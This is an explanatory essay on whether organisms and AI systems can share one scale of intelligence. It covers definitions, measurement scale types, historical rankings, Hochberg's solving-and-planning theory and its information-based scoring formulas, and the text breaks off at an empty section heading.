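# Common Scales of Intelligence for Organisms and AI Systems: Ability Levels, Measurement and the Question of Superiority

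## What it means to put organisms and machines on one scale

A common scale of intelligence puts single cells, animals, people, computer programs and, in some proposals, inanimate matter in one ranking. The idea of ranking living things this way is ancient, but including machines is fairly new. AI has revived interest in such scales because people already compare AI systems with humans, mostly by human standards. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that the press misleads the public when it keeps judging AI by IQ tests and college entrance exams.

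A single scale of intelligence might include a slime mould, a crow, a six-year-old child and a language model. The slime mould is a brainless organism that creeps over rotting wood in search of food. The crow hides food and finds it again. The child talks and is learning to read. The language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, writes essays and computer code but has no body and never needs to eat. Ranking the four by vocabulary puts the model first, with the crow and the slime mould tied for last. Ranking them by how well they would manage alone in a wood for a week roughly reverses the order. Neither seems to be a ranking by intelligence, and it is hard to say what would be.

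### Systems and their abilities

"System" is the neutral word for anything on the scale, whether a physical process, an organism, a group, a machine or a computer program. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2023) uses the word a little more narrowly, for an object that uses outside energy to lower entropy (roughly, disorder), as an embryo does when it develops or a body does when it keeps its internal conditions steady.

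An ability is a stable capacity to succeed at a kind of task. Testers observe only performance, meaning what a system does on a given test, and infer the ability from performance on many tasks of the same kind. Performance can understate or overstate ability. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes Kate Allatt, a patient with locked-in syndrome whom others took to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored nothing on any ordinary test. In the other direction, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program in 2003 that did relatively well on many IQ tests, but nobody would credit it with the abilities that the same score suggests in a person.

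### Definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with its surroundings, it concerns success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change. They combined these into their own definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), explains that coping with a fully known environment is not enough, because an intelligent agent has to handle possibilities that nobody can fully anticipate. All four candidates count as intelligent under this definition, though the slime mould does so only for a narrow range of goals.

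The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Chen points out that this definition excludes cats, dogs, infants, and people who cannot take the test because they cannot read or communicate. Of the four candidates, only the child and the language model could take one. Even their scores are hard to compare, because an IQ score measures how far someone is from the human average, in units of the spread of human scores. A rise from 50 to 55 might be a large step for an AI system but look trivial on a scale fitted to people.

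William James's idea of intelligence as flexible problem-solving is more inclusive. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) adopts it and concludes that it does not rule out AI. A loop of code that steps through a list of numbers probably lacks the flexibility, but the paper calls for experiments to settle such cases, since a system can have properties that nobody wrote into its algorithm. Hochberg defines intelligence most broadly, as the resolution of uncertainty that produces a result or reaches a goal. By that definition, even a growing crystal might have a bare minimum of intelligence, because physical laws can bring about a local drop in entropy.

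Chen compares the definitions using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that when scientists replace an everyday concept with an exact one, the replacement is neither true nor false, only more or less satisfactory. It should stay reasonably close to ordinary use, have exact wording, help in finding general laws and, other things being equal, be simple. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of "fish", which had included whales and seals, with one that left them out, and the change was worth the loss of familiarity. By the same standards, Boring's definition is exact and has been useful in research on people, but it fits other subjects badly. Hochberg's is too broad, since it includes crystals, which few people would call intelligent.

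The word "intelligence" may have no single meaning to make exact. Carnap concluded this about "probability", which he said had been used for two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, that no broader concept could cover. Chen wants "intelligence" to mean the same thing in "she is more intelligent than he" and in a comparison of two AI agents, and a common scale is possible only if it does.

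### Kinds of scale

Even with a definition, a researcher still has to know what kind of ranking it supports. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its 19 members ended as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought they were really arguing about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed that to measure is to assign numerals by a rule, and that different rules give different kinds of scale.

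| Kind of scale | What one can say on it | Harmless change to the numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered classes (nominal) | These two belong to the same class | Any swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordered levels (ordinal) | This one ranks above that one | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Equal intervals (interval) | This gap is as large as that gap | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Celsius, calendar dates |
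| Ratios (ratio) | This one has twice as much as that one | Multiply by a positive number | Length, weight |

The column of harmless changes can be used to test whether a comparison is meaningful. If a researcher can change the numbers in that way without losing information, any comparison that the change would upset is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of two objects at 30 and 60 degrees Celsius. The hotter one is not twice as hot, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at 86 and 140 degrees, and on the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, the hotter one is only about a tenth higher.

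Averaging ordered levels can mislead. If system A reaches level 1 on one task and level 4 on another, while system B reaches level 3 on both, B has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But the labels indicate only order, so the top level could be called 10 instead of 4, and A would then have the higher average, 5.5 against 3. Stevens conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results from such averages anyway. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, go further and object to using his four scale types to guide the design of statistical software. Their objection concerns the choice of statistical methods, and it does not justify saying "twice as intelligent" on a scale that has only an order.

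Carnap listed IQ alongside temperature as a quantitative concept. Stevens was more careful and classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though their makers try to approximate equal intervals. He also said psychologists need not define zero intelligence, because the amount of a human trait is usually large compared with the differences between people. That is reasonable for a scale of people, but not for one that extends to slime moulds and crystals, because its makers have to decide what, if anything, has no intelligence.

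A ranking can also be a partial order, which falls between ordered levels and unordered classes. In a total order, any two members are either ranked or tied, but a partial order leaves some pairs unranked because each member is ahead on something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crow scores 8 for remembering where food is and 2 for learning a rule from a demonstration, and that a child scores 3 and 9. A cautious rule puts one system above another only if it does at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. By that rule, neither the crow nor the child ranks above the other. Adding up the scores puts the child ahead, 12 to 10, while counting memory double puts the crow ahead, 18 to 15. A total always yields a ranking, but here which one ranks higher depends on the weights. Under the cautious rule, testing more abilities can remove an existing ranking, and it can never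 rank a pair in which each side already has an advantage.

A ranking sometimes has gaps only because we lack knowledge. Chen imagines someone who cannot take an IQ test because of communication difficulties but is more intelligent than a person who takes it and scores low. The two still have a ranking, but the test cannot reveal it.

### What "higher" can mean

In everyday talk, people who call one organism or machine "higher" than another may mean several largely unrelated things. They may mean that it performs better on some task, that it appeared later in evolution, that it has a more complex makeup, or that it matters more morally. Evolutionary age and complexity are themselves different, since bacteria alive today have as long an ancestry as crows but are much simpler. A pocket calculator divides faster than any six-year-old, but it has no place on the tree of life, and nobody concludes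 that it matters more than the child.

Hochberg sorts systems into classes by their abilities, but writes that the classes do not signify "quality, value or superiority". He relates them to what he calls the intelligence niche, meaning the environments, capacities and goals relevant to a given system. The history of such rankings gives a reason for the disclaimer.

### From the scale of nature to Morgan's canon

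In *The History of Animals*, Aristotle described an "upward scale" from lifeless things through plants to animals, with steps so small that nobody can fix the exact line between one kind and the next. He thought sponges were like plants in every respect and sea anemones were between plants and animals. He also thought that some mental qualities differ between people and animals only in amount, and that a person may have more of one while an animal has more of another. Other qualities, he thought, are only analogous. This comes close to a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked. In *On the Generation of Animals*, however, he ranked things by worth, arguing that soul is better than body and that a living thing is therefore better than a lifeless one.

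Medieval Christian and Islamic thinkers turned this into the great chain of being, which descended from God through angels, humans, animals and plants to minerals. Each rank had all the attributes of the ranks below it, plus others, and God had fixed the order permanently. Some writers argue that the chain also helped kings discourage rebellion by making their position look like part of God's design. Biologists replaced the chain with a branching tree in the early twentieth century.

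The theory of evolution did not do away with the ladder at once. In 1883 the zoologist Romanes, to whom Darwin had given all his manuscripts on psychology, published a chart of the mind with fifty levels in *Mental Evolution in Animals*. The chart is a tree, with intellect branching to one side and emotion to the other. Columns beside it place groups of animals and ages of human infants on the same fifty levels. The lowest levels hold little more than excitable protoplasm. Romanes spread consciousness over levels 14 to 19 because he could find no line at which it begins. Animals stop at level 28. Five years later, *Mental Evolution in Man* extended the argument to human faculties with a similar diagram.

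He meant the levels to represent degrees of elaboration, not intervals of time. He considered any division of the mind into faculties artificial, though convenient for analysis, and admitted that he had completed parts of the chart largely by speculation. Even so, its fifty levels make the scale look much more exact than the evidence behind it.

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan thought that Romanes relied too heavily on anecdotes and read too much human thought into animals. Morgan's terrier Tony could open a garden gate, which looked like insight to anyone who had not seen the many failed attempts that Morgan had watched and recorded. In 1892 Morgan drew a rule from this lesson, known as Morgan's canon. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) quotes the 1894 wording, which says that an action may not be attributed to a "higher psychical faculty" if a faculty lower on the psychological scale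 can explain it. In later editions Morgan clarified that "processes" could replace "faculties". Thomas calls the canon perhaps the most misrepresented statement in the history of comparative psychology. The canon did not rule out all complex interpretations, since Morgan later allowed them for a species that had given independent signs of high intelligence.

Morgan's canon requires a ranking of mental processes, because a researcher who wants to prefer the lower explanation has to know which one is lower. Critics have complained that Morgan left no practical way to tell. According to the encyclopedia entry *Morgan, Conwy Lloyd*, he also argued that a mind with a higher state must have all the states below it. So psychologists kept a vertical ranking even in the rule they used to restrain claims about clever animals. In the canon, "higher" describes a mental process and not an animal's worth,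 so a dog is no worse a creature for having learned by trial and error.

### Four positions

Researchers today disagree about how much of this picture to keep. Some, including Hochberg, sort systems into ordered levels by the abilities they have, because they think some abilities presuppose others. Others follow Legg and Hutter and seek a single number for how well a system reaches its goals across many environments. A third group prefers a profile, which gives each ability a separate score with no total, and accepts that many pairs of systems then can't be ranked. Some critics reject a common scale altogether, because evolution produces branching lineages rather than a ranked series and, in their view, systems as different as a crow and a language model share no ability that one test could measure in both.

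## Ordering systems by the abilities they have

A scale of ability levels ranks systems by the kinds of task they can do at all, regardless of how well they do them. Its main attraction is that it can produce a ranking without weights. The cautious rule could not rank the crow and the child, but this problem cannot arise if abilities nest. Suppose no system can have ability B without A, or C without B. Every system then has none of the three, only A, A and B, or all three. Any two systems therefore either tie, or one has all the other's abilities and at least one more.

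The resulting ranking is coarse because two systems with the same abilities tie even if one uses them far better. As on any ordinal scale, the distances between levels have no meaning. A single system with a higher ability but not a lower one would contradict the ranking. Anyone who defends ability levels must therefore explain why one ability presupposes another, not just order abilities by how impressive people find them.

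### Solving and planning

In *Towards a Theory of Intelligences* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg offers a rationale for a scale that runs from crystals to people. He builds most of the theory on two abilities.

Solving, in his sense, means resolving the uncertainty in one step towards a goal without considering later steps. Planning means dividing the goal into subgoals and choosing among sequences of them. He usually illustrates the difference with chess. A player who picks the best-looking move in the current position is solving, while one who picks a move because of what it will allow three moves later is planning. Players who also treat the opening, middle game and endgame as stages, each with its own strategy and sequence of moves, are planning hierarchically, because each step of the higher plan is a goal with its own plan.

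A system that is good at solving problems can still fail. One error can spoil a long calculation, and the system's subgoals may together leave out something the goal requires. Planning helps with both kinds of failure. A planner can also make a goal easier by rearranging its surroundings, or settle for a good-enough result.

Planning depends on solving, but solving does not depend on planning. A plan achieves nothing unless something can carry out its steps, while a system that solves well may reach a simple goal without any plan. Hochberg adds that planning need not be harder than solving, because "higher" in this theory refers to what an ability depends on. One step of a mathematical proof can be far harder than deciding the order of a morning's errands.

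This argument shows only that planning is useless without solving, not that planning cannot exist without it. The difference hardly matters for organisms, because natural selection is unlikely to build up an ability that uses resources and brings no benefit. It matters more for machines, because an engineer can build a program that only draws up plans and leaves other machines or people to carry them out.

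Planning takes time, energy and working memory, and uncertainty grows steeply the further ahead a system looks. When goals are simple, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. As goals become more complex relative to what a system can do, solving alone stops working, and first basic planning and then hierarchical planning allow it to reach more goals. Hochberg expects a new level to evolve only when the abilities underneath it already exist and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He therefore infers that solving abilities had already diversified to some degree before planning appeared, and he expects the same order in the development of an individual.

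He predicts that success on simple goals should follow solving ability, and that success on complex goals should follow planning ability more closely. He knows of no direct test, but he cites an experiment by Duncan and colleagues (2017) in which people of differing ability performed about equally well when an examiner separated complex problems into parts for them. This supports one half of the asymmetry by showing that people can solve the parts of a problem that they would have failed to divide themselves. It does not show whether anyone can plan without being able to solve, and an experiment on living people can't reveal which ability evolved first.

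### Four steps from crystals to people

Hochberg describes intelligence as growing in four steps. The first, resolving a local uncertainty, is common to all systems. Even a growing crystal does this, though barely. Its atoms or molecules supply the information, physical and chemical forces process it, and the result is order. Some crystals form less easily than others, but where only one route leads from the disordered mineral to the crystal, nothing novel or surprising can happen along the way. A crystal does not set goals, choose between alternatives or correct errors.

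The crystal's place on the scale has become harder to defend as the theory has developed. In 2024 Hochberg described intelligence as the resolution of uncertainty, which a crystal arguably achieves. The 2025 version describes it as the *ability* to resolve uncertainty, but also says that natural physical systems have no abilities "as such" and can only react. Keeping crystals on the scale therefore requires a looser standard for them than for everything above them.

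The second step is the ability to relate local uncertainties in sequence, which Hochberg attributes to most organisms. A swimming bacterium could illustrate this, though the example is not Hochberg's. In effect, the bacterium compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and it tends to keep its course if the concentration is rising. Hochberg thinks simpler organisms face difficulties in the present or the very near future, such as switching between metabolic pathways or patterns of movement, and not in long-range planning.

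At the third step, a system can integrate two or more uncertainties to reach a goal more accurately and efficiently. Hochberg reserves this step for cognitively complex animals and humans. A crow hiding food, for example, may have to consider together how safe the site is, whether another bird is watching and how soon the food will spoil. Hochberg mentions brain regions in birds, mammals and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) that allow them to perceive more sharply and anticipate events in the near future.

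The fourth and last step is general intelligence, which Hochberg finds only in humans. The earlier steps are things a system does with uncertainties, namely resolving one, linking several in order, and combining them. "General intelligence" doesn't name a further operation of this kind. Hochberg suggests that the later steps reflect better solving and, for more complex goals, hierarchical planning. But he also gives much of the credit to culture, which he classes as a "proxy", his term for a support outside the individual system, such as a tool, a social group or a technology. If he is right about culture, the fourth step partly describes human groups, and it is unclear which ability a tester should look for in one person.

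### The grid of abilities and systems

Hochberg also sets out the levels in a grid that is more detailed than the four steps. The grid groups abilities under three functions. Generic operators are all-purpose abilities for handling information, such as memory and logic. Goal instruments are the abilities a system applies directly to a goal, namely solving and planning. Goal optimization concerns the quality of the result. Each ability appears only at the lowest level where Hochberg thinks it occurs, though more advanced forms may exist at higher levels.

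The table has five columns, one each for physical systems, AI and humans, and two for other organisms. The first class of other organisms contains single-celled organisms, fungi, plants and most invertebrates. The second contains vertebrates, cephalopods, some social insects and, more surprisingly, some social microbes. The entries below are from an earlier version of the theory, and brackets mark those that are uncertain or partial.

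| Function and level | Abilities | Physical | AI | First biological class | Second biological class | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic operators, basic | Information retrieval, sorting, basic relations, computation, error correction, prediction | (yes) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Generic operators, intermediate | Learning, logic, working memory, recombination, morphing, simple dimensionality | no | yes | (yes) | yes | yes |
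| Generic operators, higher | Abstraction, complex hierarchy, flexibility, creativity, generalization | no | no | no | (yes) | yes |
| Goal instruments, basic | Solving | (yes) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Goal instruments, higher | Planning | no | no | no | (yes) | yes |
| Goal optimization, basic | Efficiency | (yes) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Goal optimization, intermediate | Accuracy | no | (yes) | (yes) | yes | yes |
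| Goal optimization, higher | Completeness | no | no | no | (yes) | yes |

The brackets in the grid are somewhat ambiguous because they could mean "uncertain" or "partial". The bracketed entry for planning in the second biological class could mean that nobody is sure whether any of these animals plan, or that some plan and others don't. That entry covers both crows and goldfish, and an observer might be confident about one and doubtful about the other.

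The columns nest, as a scale of ability levels requires. If a bracketed entry counts for more than a "no" and less than a "yes", each type of system matches or exceeds the type below it in every row, so the cautious rule ranks all five. From lowest to highest, they are physical systems, the first biological class, AI, the second biological class and humans. Of the four candidates from the introduction, the slime mould (which belongs with the single-celled organisms) therefore ranks lowest, followed by the language model, the crow and the child.

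However, the nesting is partly a product of broad categories. The three rows of higher abilities have identical entries, so the grid does not show whether planning requires abstraction, abstraction requires planning, or neither requires the other. The ranking also applies to whole classes, so it does not establish that every member of the second biological class outranks every member of the first.

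The theory orders systems in three ways, and AI's position differs in each. In the grid, AI sits above most of life because of the row for learning, logic and working memory, where AI has a firm entry and the first biological class has only a bracketed one. In the four steps, AI appears only at the first step, by implication, among "all systems". Most organisms reach the second step, so a bacterium outranks a language model there. Hochberg also describes a hypothetical hierarchy of complexity that rises from physical to artificial to biological systems and then to humans, which places AI above crystals but below all of life. Whether a plant ranks above or below a computer program therefore depends on the ordering used.

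The mismatch probably arises partly because the two schemes use different criteria. The steps concern how a system connects one uncertainty with another, while much of the grid concerns general-purpose tools for handling information, which computers have in abundance. Hochberg lists how these generic abilities relate to solving and planning as a priority for future work. Another problem is that the single AI column has to cover both a pocket calculator and a language model. The entries also reflect a judgement about AI at one time, which may already be out of date for newer systems.

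He calls it premature to claim that the grid's distinctions have a solid scientific basis. He also says that sorting abilities into levels is partly subjective, because one ability may operate at several levels. He acknowledges many exceptions among organisms; for example, some birds and cephalopods match or surpass some mammals.

Hochberg's claims for the theory have become more cautious. The title changed from *A Theory of Intelligences* to *Towards a Theory of Intelligences*. In 2024 Hochberg promised general equations and testable predictions. The 2025 version offers "indicators" instead, and Hochberg writes there that rigorous testable predictions are not yet possible. The definition of planning also changed slightly, from dividing a goal into a *sequence* of subgoals to dividing it into a *set or sequence*, which allows for plans whose parts need no particular order. The preprints also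 led to a peer-reviewed article. The two central abilities, the four steps and the denial of superiority changed little between the 2024 and 2025 versions.

### The disclaimer and the intelligence niche

In the 2025 version of that denial, Hochberg writes that classifying systems "does not signify differences in performance (quality, value, or superiority)". The brackets explain what he means by performance, so he is mainly denying that systems in higher classes perform better. He does not discuss moral worth separately, but readers would use "value" and "superiority" to describe it, so the disclaimer at least discourages them from treating the classes as a ranking of worth.

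His reason is that each system has its own intelligence niche. He adapts the idea from ecology, where a species' fundamental niche is the set of conditions in which it could persist, and its realized niche is the narrower set in which it actually lives. An intelligence niche has the same two layers. Learning and evolution can widen the fundamental niche. Proxies can widen the realized niche by improving what a system already does or by letting it do something new, as a boat does for people who cannot swim far. Even members of one species have niches that only partly overlap. Two musicians, for example, may share a general musical ability although neither can play the other's instrument.

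On this view, a missing ability need not be a defect. A bacterium's goals are mostly simple, and planning would take time and energy for little return. A lineage in such a niche is not still developing toward a higher level, and the ability to plan might leave it worse off. Hochberg calls comparisons of intelligence across the tree of life largely meaningless if they leave out environments and species' niches. In 2025 he added common ancestry to that list.

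The niche argument works best when comparing systems that each do well in their own surroundings, and less well when two systems pursue the same goal. Hochberg himself expects planners to achieve complex goals that pure solvers cannot, which is a difference in performance in any ordinary sense. The disclaimer is easier to accept if it means that no class is better overall, at everything or for every purpose. Even then, it leaves open whether ranking systems by ability can be kept separate from ranking them by worth.

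The argument is hard to apply to AI. Most organisms have goals of their own, such as survival and reproduction, which help to define their niches. Hochberg regards current AI as a proxy for human intelligence, so its niche is largely an extension of ours. He allows that more general systems might one day gain some autonomy from humans. Until then, it is not obvious what a language model needs to be good at for its own sake, so there is no clear standard by which it could count as well adapted without planning.

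### Other reasons for putting one level after another

Hochberg's scale is one of several, and they differ most in what determines the order of their levels. The robot-control engineer James Albus proposed an early one in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991). He defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where appropriate action makes success more likely. He described an intelligent system as a stack of control levels. Each level receives a goal from the level above, breaks it into smaller goals and passes them down, until the lowest level drives the muscles or motors. With each level up, the planning horizon becomes roughly ten times longer and the detail roughly ten times coarser. For example, when someone decides to buy bread, a lower level plans the route, the level below that plans the next few paces, and a still lower level controls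 the bending of the knee.

The levels in Albus's stack are ordered by delegation, since a higher level can act only through the levels below it. This is close to Hochberg's claim that planning needs solving. But Albus's levels all operate at once inside one system, so they primarily describe how that system is organized. Ranking systems by this scheme requires counting the levels in each, and two systems with the same number of levels may have unrelated goals.

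In 2022, the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a simpler division for machines: one mode reacts to what the system perceives, and the other reasons and plans, possibly at several levels. Hochberg rejects this split because he thinks reactions play a part in both solving and planning. He instead distinguishes handling one subgoal from identifying two or more. Where a theorist draws the lowest boundary largely determines which systems reach the second level, so a fast reflex that LeCun would assign to the lower mode could be part of a plan in Hochberg's scheme.

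The philosopher Daniel Dennett ordered creatures by how they find out that an action is a bad idea. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he described a tower of "generate and test", in which creatures on every floor use trial and error but differ in where the trials take place. Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection tests the designs by killing off the poor ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different behaviours during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures first test possible actions in an inner model of the world. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, improve their inner testing with tools from their culture, above all words.

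Each floor of the tower remedies a weakness of the floor below. A Skinnerian creature learns from its mistakes only if it survives them, while a Popperian creature can avoid fatal mistakes. Each floor also depends on those below it, because an inner model is useful only if it contains accurate information about the world, which must come from evolution or learning. All organisms are Darwinian, some of those are also Skinnerian, and so on up the tower. Dennett's top floor resembles Hochberg's fourth step, since both use culture to separate humans from other animals.

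Dennett and Hochberg disagree about the middle levels. Dennett thought that Popperian creatures were common and included fish and even many invertebrates, because he required only that an animal use information about its surroundings to sort through its options before acting. Hochberg lists planning only in brackets for vertebrates and a few others, and not at all for most invertebrates. Both describe considering options before acting, but Hochberg also requires a division into subgoals. An animal's rank can therefore depend as much on how demanding the definition of a level is as on what the animal does.

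Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein, in *Transitions in Cognitive Evolution* (2023), think levels should be based on changes in the nervous system that altered what could evolve afterwards, rather than on lists of abilities. They propose five such transitions, each of which produced a different computational architecture, or pattern of information flow. A decentralized system, such as a jellyfish's, is a network of nerve cells with no overall centre. A centralized system brings information together in one place. A recurrent system, such as an insect's brain, feeds its output back into earlier stages of processing. A laminated system stacks recurrent circuits in layers that can work in parallel. A reflective system, which they attribute to humans, can reorganize its own flow of information.

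On this account, the levels come in order because each architecture makes the next one possible. Feedback between the parts of a brain, for instance, requires a brain with parts. Selection may have favoured a new architecture because it was more efficient or more robust, not because it made animals cleverer, and new cognitive abilities then became possible as a side effect. Some lineages may have developed those abilities and others not, so two animals with the same architecture can differ widely in what they can do. The scheme is therefore a weaker guide to present abilities than Hochberg's grid, but it better explains why whole branches of the tree of life lack some abilities. It is also much narrower in scope, because it starts with nervous systems and so leaves out crystals, slime moulds and computer programs.

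Researchers have also ranked machines by ability, though some of their scales have little basis for the order of the levels. In *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Feng Liu, Yong Shi and Ying Liu proposed seven grades, numbered zero to six, based on how a system takes in, stores, creates and passes on knowledge. A stone is in grade 1 because it exchanges no information with a human tester. A washing machine whose program never changes after it leaves the factory is in grade 2, a phone or computer that accepts new software is in grade 3, and a system that shares knowledge over the internet is in grade 4. Humans are in grade 5 because they create new knowledge, and grade 6 is for a hypothetical being whose knowledge and powers grow without limit.

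Some of these grades describe a machine's equipment more than its abilities. An internet connection moves a program up a grade without necessarily making it better at solving anything. The fourth grade also does not require the third, since a manufacturer could connect a device whose software nobody can update. The scheme is now mainly of historical interest. It would put many current AI systems in the fourth grade, alongside ordinary websites, simply because they are online.

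## Turning solving and planning into numbers

Hochberg also offers formulas that could distinguish between systems at the same ability level. Each formula scores one system on one goal by how much useful information the system gains while pursuing it. The formulas changed substantially between the May 2024 and April 2025 versions, and some changes affect which of two systems scores higher.

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes when both answers are equally likely. If a ship occupies one unknown square on a four-by-four board, there are 4 bits of uncertainty, because four questions that each halve the remaining squares will find it. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) measures a question in the game Battleship by the number of bits its answer should remove on average. A question with more than two possible answers can remove more than one bit. Asking for the ship's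 row on the four-by-four board removes 2 bits, since the answer leaves four squares.

### Solving

Hochberg treats a goal as a path through subgoals, each of which holds some information that helps towards the goal. In the 2024 version, the solving score U is the average share of this information that the system gains:

U = (1/N) × Σ (Uₙ / Ûₙ)

N is the number of subgoals the system visits, Uₙ is the useful information it gains at subgoal n, and Ûₙ is the useful information available there. Σ adds up the shares Uₙ/Ûₙ for all the subgoals. If a player asks for the ship's row but crosses out only 8 of the 12 squares that the answer excludes, 8 squares remain, so the player has gained 1 bit out of 2, a share of 0.5. If the player then asks for the column and uses the answer fully, the second share is 1 and U is 0.75.

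The 2025 version measures all the uncertainty at a subgoal and multiplies it by Γ̂ₙ, the fraction that is useful. The arithmetic hardly changes, but the new symbol makes it clear that someone has to decide which information counts as useful. This is easy to decide for a game of Battleship but much harder when studying a crow in a wood.

A simple average has an obvious weakness. A system that visits one trivial subgoal, learns everything there and gives up scores a perfect 1. Hochberg gives a second formula that avoids this by weighting each share by Rₙ, the subgoal's contribution to the goal:

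Uᴿ = Σ Rₙ × (Uₙ / Ûₙ)

This is the 2025 form with Γ̂ₙ left out, and its weights add up to at most 1. The 2024 form is equivalent, since it divides by N and its weights average at most 1. Suppose a system gains 0.9 of the information at one subgoal and 0.1 at another. Its simple average is 0.5. Its weighted score is 0.74 if the first subgoal makes up 80% of the goal, and 0.26 if it makes up 20%.

Neither formula handles a step with nothing left to learn. In the version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), one player gains information both by asking questions and by acting on the board. A player who already knows where a ship is learns nothing by hitting it, but still has to hit it to win. The share for that step is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. One could leave such steps out, since Hochberg accepts that a system may reach its goal despite gaining no information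 at some subgoals, but then a crow that remembers exactly where its food is would get no credit for digging it up.

### Planning

The planning score A compares the path a system chose with the best path available. It concerns how much information the subgoals on each path contain, regardless of how much the system manages to extract. The 2024 version uses averages:

A = (Σ Ûₙ / N) / (Σ Ũ_g / G)

Ũ_g is the information available at subgoal g on the best path, and G is the number of subgoals on that path. Hochberg divides by N and G to account for efficiency, since a path with the same information in fewer subgoals has a higher average.

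Because the planning score uses averages, a system can also raise its score by stopping early. Suppose the subgoals on the best path contain 8, 4 and 4 bits, and a system visits the 8-bit subgoal and then quits. It averages 8 bits per subgoal, while the best path averages 16/3, or about 5.3, so its planning score is 1.5. A system that follows the whole best path scores only 1, although its path contains twice as much information. The 2024 formula for planning on several levels adds up one ratio for each sequence of subgoals without dividing by the number of sequences, so a chess player who planned the opening, middle game and endgame perfectly would score 3 instead of 1.

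Hochberg repaired both faults in 2025 by dividing one total by another:

A = Σ Γ̂ₙÛₙ / Σ Γ̃ₙŨₙ

The numerator is the useful information on the chosen path, and the denominator is the useful information on the best path. The system that quits after the 8-bit subgoal now scores 8/16, or 0.5. The score can't exceed 1 if the same information isn't counted twice. But the formula no longer measures efficiency, so a system that covers the 16 bits in three steps scores the same as one that takes thirty. Both versions also include the ratio of the agent's weighted solving score to the score it would get on the best path, which shows how much it lost by choosing its steps without a plan.

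A system can get a high planning score without planning. Hochberg stresses that his formulas describe the outcome of events and not the processes behind them, so a system that finds the best path by luck gets the same A as one that worked it out. The score therefore can't settle the doubtful entries for planning in his grid of abilities. Settling them would take many tasks whose best paths a system is unlikely to find repeatedly by luck.

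### Combining the two scores

The 2024 version combines solving and planning in a single index:

I = U(α + βA), where α + β = 1

Here, U is the weighted solving score, and the positive constants α and β determine how much planning matters. If β is close to 0, the index is nearly the same as U, and if β is close to 1, it is nearly U multiplied by A. Because U multiplies everything, a system that solves nothing scores zero however good its path is, which fits the claim that planning is useless without solving. As long as A is at most 1, planning can only reduce a penalty, so even a perfect planner scores no higher than its U.

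The constants can determine which agent scores higher. Suppose agent 1 has U = 0.5 and A = 0.67, while agent 2 has U = 0.4 and A = 1. Agent 1 extracts more from each subgoal, but agent 2 chooses the best path.

| Weight on solving alone (α) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.40 | Agent 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | About equal |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Agent 2 |

The theory does not fix α. Hochberg admits that the weights are arbitrary in any definition of intelligence with several components, and gives an example from testing. One candidate uses an efficient method but gets the wrong answer, while another uses a poor method and gets the right one, perhaps by guessing. A multiple-choice test would give the second candidate the higher score, but an examiner who cares about the method would prefer the first.

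Tying the weights to the goal could justify them, but the theory has no rule for calculating β from a goal's complexity, so two researchers with identical data could choose different values and publish opposite rankings. Hochberg expects planning to matter more as goals become more complex, so such a rule might make β small for simple goals and large for complex ones. Agent 1 would then lead on simple goals and agent 2 on complex ones, which is sensible.

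In 2025 the constants disappeared. The new index is the useful information the system gained, as a share of the useful information on the best path:

I = Σ Uₙ / Σ Γ̃ₙŨₙ

The 2025 index is much easier to interpret, but the weighting problem remains. If each agent gains the same share of information at every subgoal, the index equals U × A, which is the old formula with α set to 0. Agent 1 then scores about 0.33 and agent 2 scores 0.40. The new index in effect fixes α at one end of its range, which puts agent 2 ahead.

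The printed derivation of this index also contains an error. An intermediate step multiplies the planning ratio by the sum of the shares gained, and the next step cancels terms in a way that is valid only for a path with a single subgoal. For example, if a path has two subgoals with 8 and 4 useful bits, a system gains 4 bits on each, and the best path has 16 useful bits, the intermediate formula gives 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, while the final one gives 8/16, or 0.5. Hochberg probably intends the final formula, because it follows if one weights each share by that subgoal's part of the best path's information.

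He also notes that the planning term drops out of the final formula, so planning is only implicit in the system's choice of subgoals. A system that finds a poor path and learns everything on it can therefore get the same score as one that finds the best path and learns little. Showing which of the two abilities a system lacks still requires reporting U and A separately.

### Difficulty

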